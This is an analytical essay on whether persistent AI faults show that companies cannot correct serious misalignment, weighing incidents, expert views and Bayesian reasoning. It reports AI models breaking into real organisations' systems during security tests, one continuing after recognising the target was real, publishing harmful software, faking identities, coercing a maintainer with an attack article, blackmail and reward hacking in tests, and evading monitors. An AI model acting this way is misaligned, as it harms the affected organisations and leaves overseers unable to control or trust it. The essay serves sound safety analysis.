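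On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

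The models were supposed to attack fictional targets. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The three models reacted differently as signs appeared that their targets were real.

| Model | Outcome | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
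| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 is the most troubling of these because, by Anthropic's account, it had a perfect score on the blackmail tests. Correcting its behaviour in one kind of dilemma didn't stop it from continuing an attack it knew was affecting a real company. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

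In the Mythos 5 case, the model wrote early in the run that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It published the software anyway because it had decided that the internet it saw was fake. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model may hide bad behaviour when it correctly suspects a test, but a model that often suspects tests can also do real harm when it is wrong.

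Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task under a false belief. That is fair for most of what happened, but less so for the runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised the truth. The company also notes that only the newest model stopped on its own, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

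The six runs amount to about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, far below the 39% that Mythos 5 reached in the weakened sandbox. The two rates are compatible because the sandbox scenarios gave the model an opportunity, whereas most of the reviewed runs presumably gave it no reason to look beyond its intended target. Anthropic says the classifiers and monitoring that protect its products would have blocked the attacks, but the models in the six runs ran without them.

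Mythos 5 behaved worse in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, also in July. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project, and that Anthropic called its conduct severe. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports unauthorized action in about 21% of tests. With only 43 tests, the true rate could be between roughly 11% and 35%. No one has published a repeat of this evaluation on Mythos 5.2, although a repeat would be a better check on the correction than Anthropic's own sandbox test.

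Coercion has also occurred outside scenarios scripted by researchers. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to a widely used software library. When one of the library's volunteer maintainers rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a tool that gives agents broad permissions, so the incident isn't evidence that any particular company's correction failed.

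### Which corrections carried over

The blackmail correction has the best record of lasting from one model to the next. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has kept it. This is probably because the company added the new material to the training of every model from Opus 4.5 onwards. A block added to one finished model, as may have happened with the Inception jailbreak, does not protect later models.

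The sandbox correction appears in two newer models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but it is too recent to tell whether it will last. The reduction in reward hacking is harder to track because the published tests keep changing. OpenAI has apparently not published results from the same covert-action tests for its current models.

Good behaviour doesn't always carry over to newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A more capable model can pose more risk even if it misbehaves no more often, because each lapse can do more damage.

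| Behaviour | Reported | Change made | Rates before and after | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | June 2025, by METR | Undisclosed for Claude Mythos Preview | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) to 3.8% (Mythos Preview), with instructions against cheating | Still found in METR's 2026 study |
| Blackmail in fictional tests | June 2025, by Anthropic | Near-copies of the test at first; broader ethical training from Opus 4.5 | 96% in one version (Opus 4) to 0% (Opus 4.5) | Carried over, by Anthropic's account; other unauthorised actions remain |
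| Covert actions | September 2025, by OpenAI and Apollo Research | Training to reason about rules against them | 13% to 0.4% (o3) | Unknown on the same tests; a similar case found in 2026 |
| Using credentials or files from outside a sandbox | 2026, by Anthropic | Not clear | 39% (Mythos 5) to 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | Low in both newer models tested |

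## What persistence implies about more serious misalignment

Anthropic and OpenAI have made some misaligned behaviour much rarer in tests, while older and simpler faults remain in their products. People who study AI risk disagree about what these faults imply about serious misalignment, in which a model does great and perhaps permanent harm while pursuing an aim its developer didn't intend. They have to reason from smaller failures because nobody has seen a catastrophe of this kind.

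### Old faults as a sign of weak control

Some people take the old faults as evidence that companies can't reliably control their models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, takes this view in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that the company's training methods depend on people supervising the model, and that people won't be able to do this reliably once models are much smarter than humans.

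Soon after ChatGPT's release, people began citing its small faults as a warning about more serious misalignment. OpenAI wanted the chatbot to stop saying certain things, employed talented people and used the best methods it had, but users still got the chatbot to say them. More training removes the examples people have found, which can be enough while each failure does little harm and the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. It would not be enough if one failure could cause a disaster, or if the model behaved well only when watched. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) compares such repairs to patching holes in a dam that is about to burst.

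Its examples include Grok, which praised Hitler and produced obscene deepfakes although it wasn't explicitly programmed to do either. Pearls and Irritations' *If we don’t control the AI industry*, a review of two books on AI, likewise concludes that Elon Musk couldn't control Grok despite his best efforts. But Grok doesn't show what the whole industry can do, since it was much easier to jailbreak than the best-defended models in FAR.AI's tests.

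Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* makes the stronger claim that safety testing can give no more than an illusion that the problem is solved. It argues that however well a model behaves in tests, its behaviour fits infinitely many interpretations of its goals, including harmful ones that would show only later. The same reasoning would rule out trusting people, since a person's good behaviour also fits infinitely many explanations. We trust people anyway because most of those explanations are unlikely, and the article doesn't show how likely the harmful interpretations are for a language model.

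### Hostile users and bad aims

A more hopeful group doubts that persistent faults in chatbots reveal much about a model's aims. Soon after ChatGPT came out, the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew part of this distinction in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), which defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He counted ChatGPT's invented facts as misalignment, along with its help for lawbreakers when OpenAI would have preferred a refusal, but he separated alignment from companies' decisions about how their products should behave. By his definition, a company that leaves an old fault in place to avoid annoying customers has made a product decision, which is little evidence about its technical ability.

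In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper shared Christiano's worry that people might come to dislike alignment research if they associated it with overcautious chatbots. But he objected to the general idea that work on today's failures and work on existential risk have little in common.

Others treat resisting hostile users and giving a model good aims as separate problems. A seriously misaligned model could do harm without the hostile user that a jailbreak requires. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. He added that resistance to attackers was still not fully solved.

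The most detailed optimistic case comes from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being "pretty nervous" in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 often cheated on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. He became more hopeful because of automated audits, which use one model to elicit misbehavior from another and a third to grade the result. Scores improved considerably in the six months between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

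Leike was most impressed by how little it took to stop the behaviour seen in the blackmail tests. Anthropic made some example answers, training prompts and data for its scoring system, and the rate fell to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That example is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations very similar to the tests. Leike has a better answer to the worry that models simply recognise tests. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. If the model had only been hiding its misbehaviour, it should have looked more misaligned after the change.

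Leike doesn't think the problem is solved. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. He plans to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that researchers trust to do it, then have it work out how to align much smarter systems. A reader objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, with nobody independent to catch it.

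Events since January have been mixed for the optimists. In the month Leike's essay appeared, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real system during a security test, which Anthropic didn't discover until August. The company's own assessment of the risk has also worsened slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that the company has since raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

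### What companies do when they know

A different worry is that a company might know its model is dangerous and keep using it. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, considers the simplest safeguard, which is for a developer to stop using a model it catches trying to escape. In the essay's words, this may seem an "absurdly weak" thing to ask. But in 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, doubted that companies would do even this much.

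A reader of Redwood Research's blog compared the situation to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft after the first crash, until a second led to public outrage and action by regulators. The reader expected less outrage over AI because its failures would be harder to see than a plane crash.

On this view, persistent faults are evidence about how companies make decisions, regardless of their engineers' abilities. Anthropic acted much more slowly on the Inception jailbreak than on the jailbreak that had taken its newest product off the market, which fits this view well. Slow disclosure also fits. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over a German wiki.

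Companies have also loosened some of their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays several criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict biology filters.

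Some evidence counts against the institutional worry. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. These are the companies' own reports, but slowing down puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors.

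If the obstacle is institutional, more effort should help a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers the existential risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks it could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

### How far old faults should change anyone's mind

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that companies can't correct serious faults in their models. The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

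| Observation | Probability if companies can't correct serious faults | Probability if they can | Belief that they can't, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor fault persists | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% |
| A fault persists although the company tried hard to fix it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| A fault disappears after the company tried hard to fix it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |

The calculation for the first row is 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70), or about 0.58. The probability changes little from its starting value of 0.5 because a company that could correct serious faults might well leave a minor one alone. It changes much more in the second row because a capable company that tried hard would usually succeed.

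Treating ten minor faults as independent evidence would be a mistake, because the same low priority may explain all of them. Independent faults would together raise the belief from 50% to about 95%, but if the ten share a cause, the last nine add very little to the first.

The actual record has cases close to each of the other two rows. Companies have tried hard to stop jailbreaks for biological weapons, and experts still find them. Anthropic tried hard to stop blackmail in its tests, and the behaviour disappeared. If each case is given the full weight of its row, they cancel out and the belief returns to 50%.

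Both cases should count for less, though. A model that recognises the blackmail tests might pass them even if its aims were as bad as before. If the chance of a perfect score is 0.6 when companies can't correct serious faults, instead of 0.2, the two cases together put the probability that companies can't correct them at 75%. But jailbreaks may also be a poor guide to misalignment. If a company that could correct a model's aims would still have a 0.6 chance of failing to stop jailbreaks, instead of 0.2, that probability returns to 50%. The answer therefore depends mostly on how closely the documented faults resemble the serious ones.

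### How serious misalignment differs

Jailbreaks persist partly because people search for them, and a rare lapse matters less when nobody is looking for it. Old jailbreaks are therefore weaker evidence about misalignment than one might infer from their number.

This is only limited reassurance, because models also misbehave without an attacker. Nobody tried to trick Claude Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, yet it acted without authorisation in about a fifth of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but that the Institute had deliberately left internet access on and the model ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general products. A capable model working towards a difficult goal can search for gaps in its restrictions,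 much as an attacker would.

Serious misalignment also differs in the failure rate that society can tolerate. A company may stop working on invented citations once they are rare enough for most customers. The remaining errors don't prove that it couldn't reduce them further, so they are weaker evidence that serious misalignment would be hard to fix. But the tolerable rate for serious misalignment is much lower, and meeting the easier standard doesn't prove that a company can meet the harder one. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in a million goes seriously wrong, there will be about one serious failure a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million realistic tests without a failure. Most lapses would fall far short of a catastrophe, and people could reverse many of them, so the tolerable rate depends on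 what the agent has the power to do.

Another reason for concern is that a misaligned model may leave no obvious sign, whereas users could see the "gorilla" label and a lawyer can look up a court case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed the January break-in. The company's first search left out a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing group in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

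Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. No user could search on this scale, so a company that keeps good records has an advantage over the public. But the search looked for only one kind of incident, and Claude might overlook behaviour that it would consider acceptable if it had done the same thing.

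Searches for hidden faults may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. A company that has struggled to remove publicly documented faults will probably have more trouble with hidden ones.

Finally, companies have had years to retry their fixes for ordinary faults. OpenAI needed several attempts to suppress its models' mentions of goblins, and Anthropic first tried to train its models not to blackmail by using close copies of the test, before it found a broader method. A company might get no second attempt with a model that escaped its control, so its record on ordinary faults may make it look more capable than it would be in an emergency.

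How much this matters depends on whether minor failures give warning before serious ones occur. The blackmail occurred in a scenario about a fictional company, so Anthropic could study and correct it without harming anyone. Leike expects models to improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, though he warns that automated AI research could leave much less time. Anthropic says one limitation of its August risk assessment is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

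The difference in attackers is therefore the main reason to discount the old failures as evidence about more serious misalignment. The successes should be discounted too, because serious misalignment requires lower failure rates, is harder to see and allows no retries.

### Low risk because of limited ability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

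The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

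This finding limits what anyone can infer from the absence of a catastrophe. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, its safety isn't evidence that its developer corrected its aims. When a reader asked Christiano how he would judge the risk from GPT-4, his main reassurance was likewise that it wasn't capable enough to take over.

Anthropic's report also cites the good behaviour of the company's earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. Pessimists draw the opposite conclusion from past faults, and both inferences have the same weaknesses. Earlier models could do less, and their developer may not have seen everything they did.

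AI models' limited ability may not protect people for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of the company's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

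OpenAI's chief scientist has reached a similar conclusion about his own field. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, distinguishes between a model that pursues the goal it is given and one that keeps to good principles in unfamiliar situations. He considers the second more important in the long run, and describes two ways of training for it, each with a weakness:

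- Developers can reward a model for following written principles while it works on tasks. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits.
- Developers can have a model learn from examples of well-behaved AI. If later training then pushes it hard towards difficult goals, it may learn to reason its way around those principles.

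Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he is less confident about OpenAI's ability to check this. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write before they act. It avoids training the models on that text, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. This method is becoming less reliable because reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

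OpenAI's chief scientist concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate internationally. The admission is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own products. Yet the essay says that OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This supports the institutional worry more than the technical one, since the company is still pursuing work that he thinks the field should not greatly accelerate.

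### What would change each view

People who think companies lack control should be more hopeful if a whole family of failures stopped appearing even in hard tests. For example, outside experts might spend a year adapting their attacks to a widely used model without finding a universal jailbreak on any dangerous subject, while the model still answered nearly all harmless questions. People who hold this view would have reason to be more pessimistic if companies greatly increased their spending and failure rates stopped falling.

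Leike's optimism depends on audit scores predicting what models do in real work. Serious unauthorised actions by models with excellent scores would count against it, especially if they became more common per task. So would a large gap between a model's behaviour when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. Christiano named abrupt shifts to a new kind of reward hacking as another warning sign. The optimists' case would be stronger if newer models took no unsanctioned actions in several hundred runs of the UK Institute's July test, and there was evidence that they believed the task was real.

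The best test of the institutional worry would be a company catching its own model in serious misbehaviour. Shlegeris's doubt would look much weaker if the company withdrew a profitable model on its own evidence, before a government or newspaper intervened. If it confirmed an escape attempt and kept selling the model unchanged, he would have been right. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o is only a mild test, because the company could restore the previous version within a day and lost little.

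Outsiders could miss most of these observations because the companies hold the data. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence, so other scientists can check the conclusions and rival companies can copy the methods that work.
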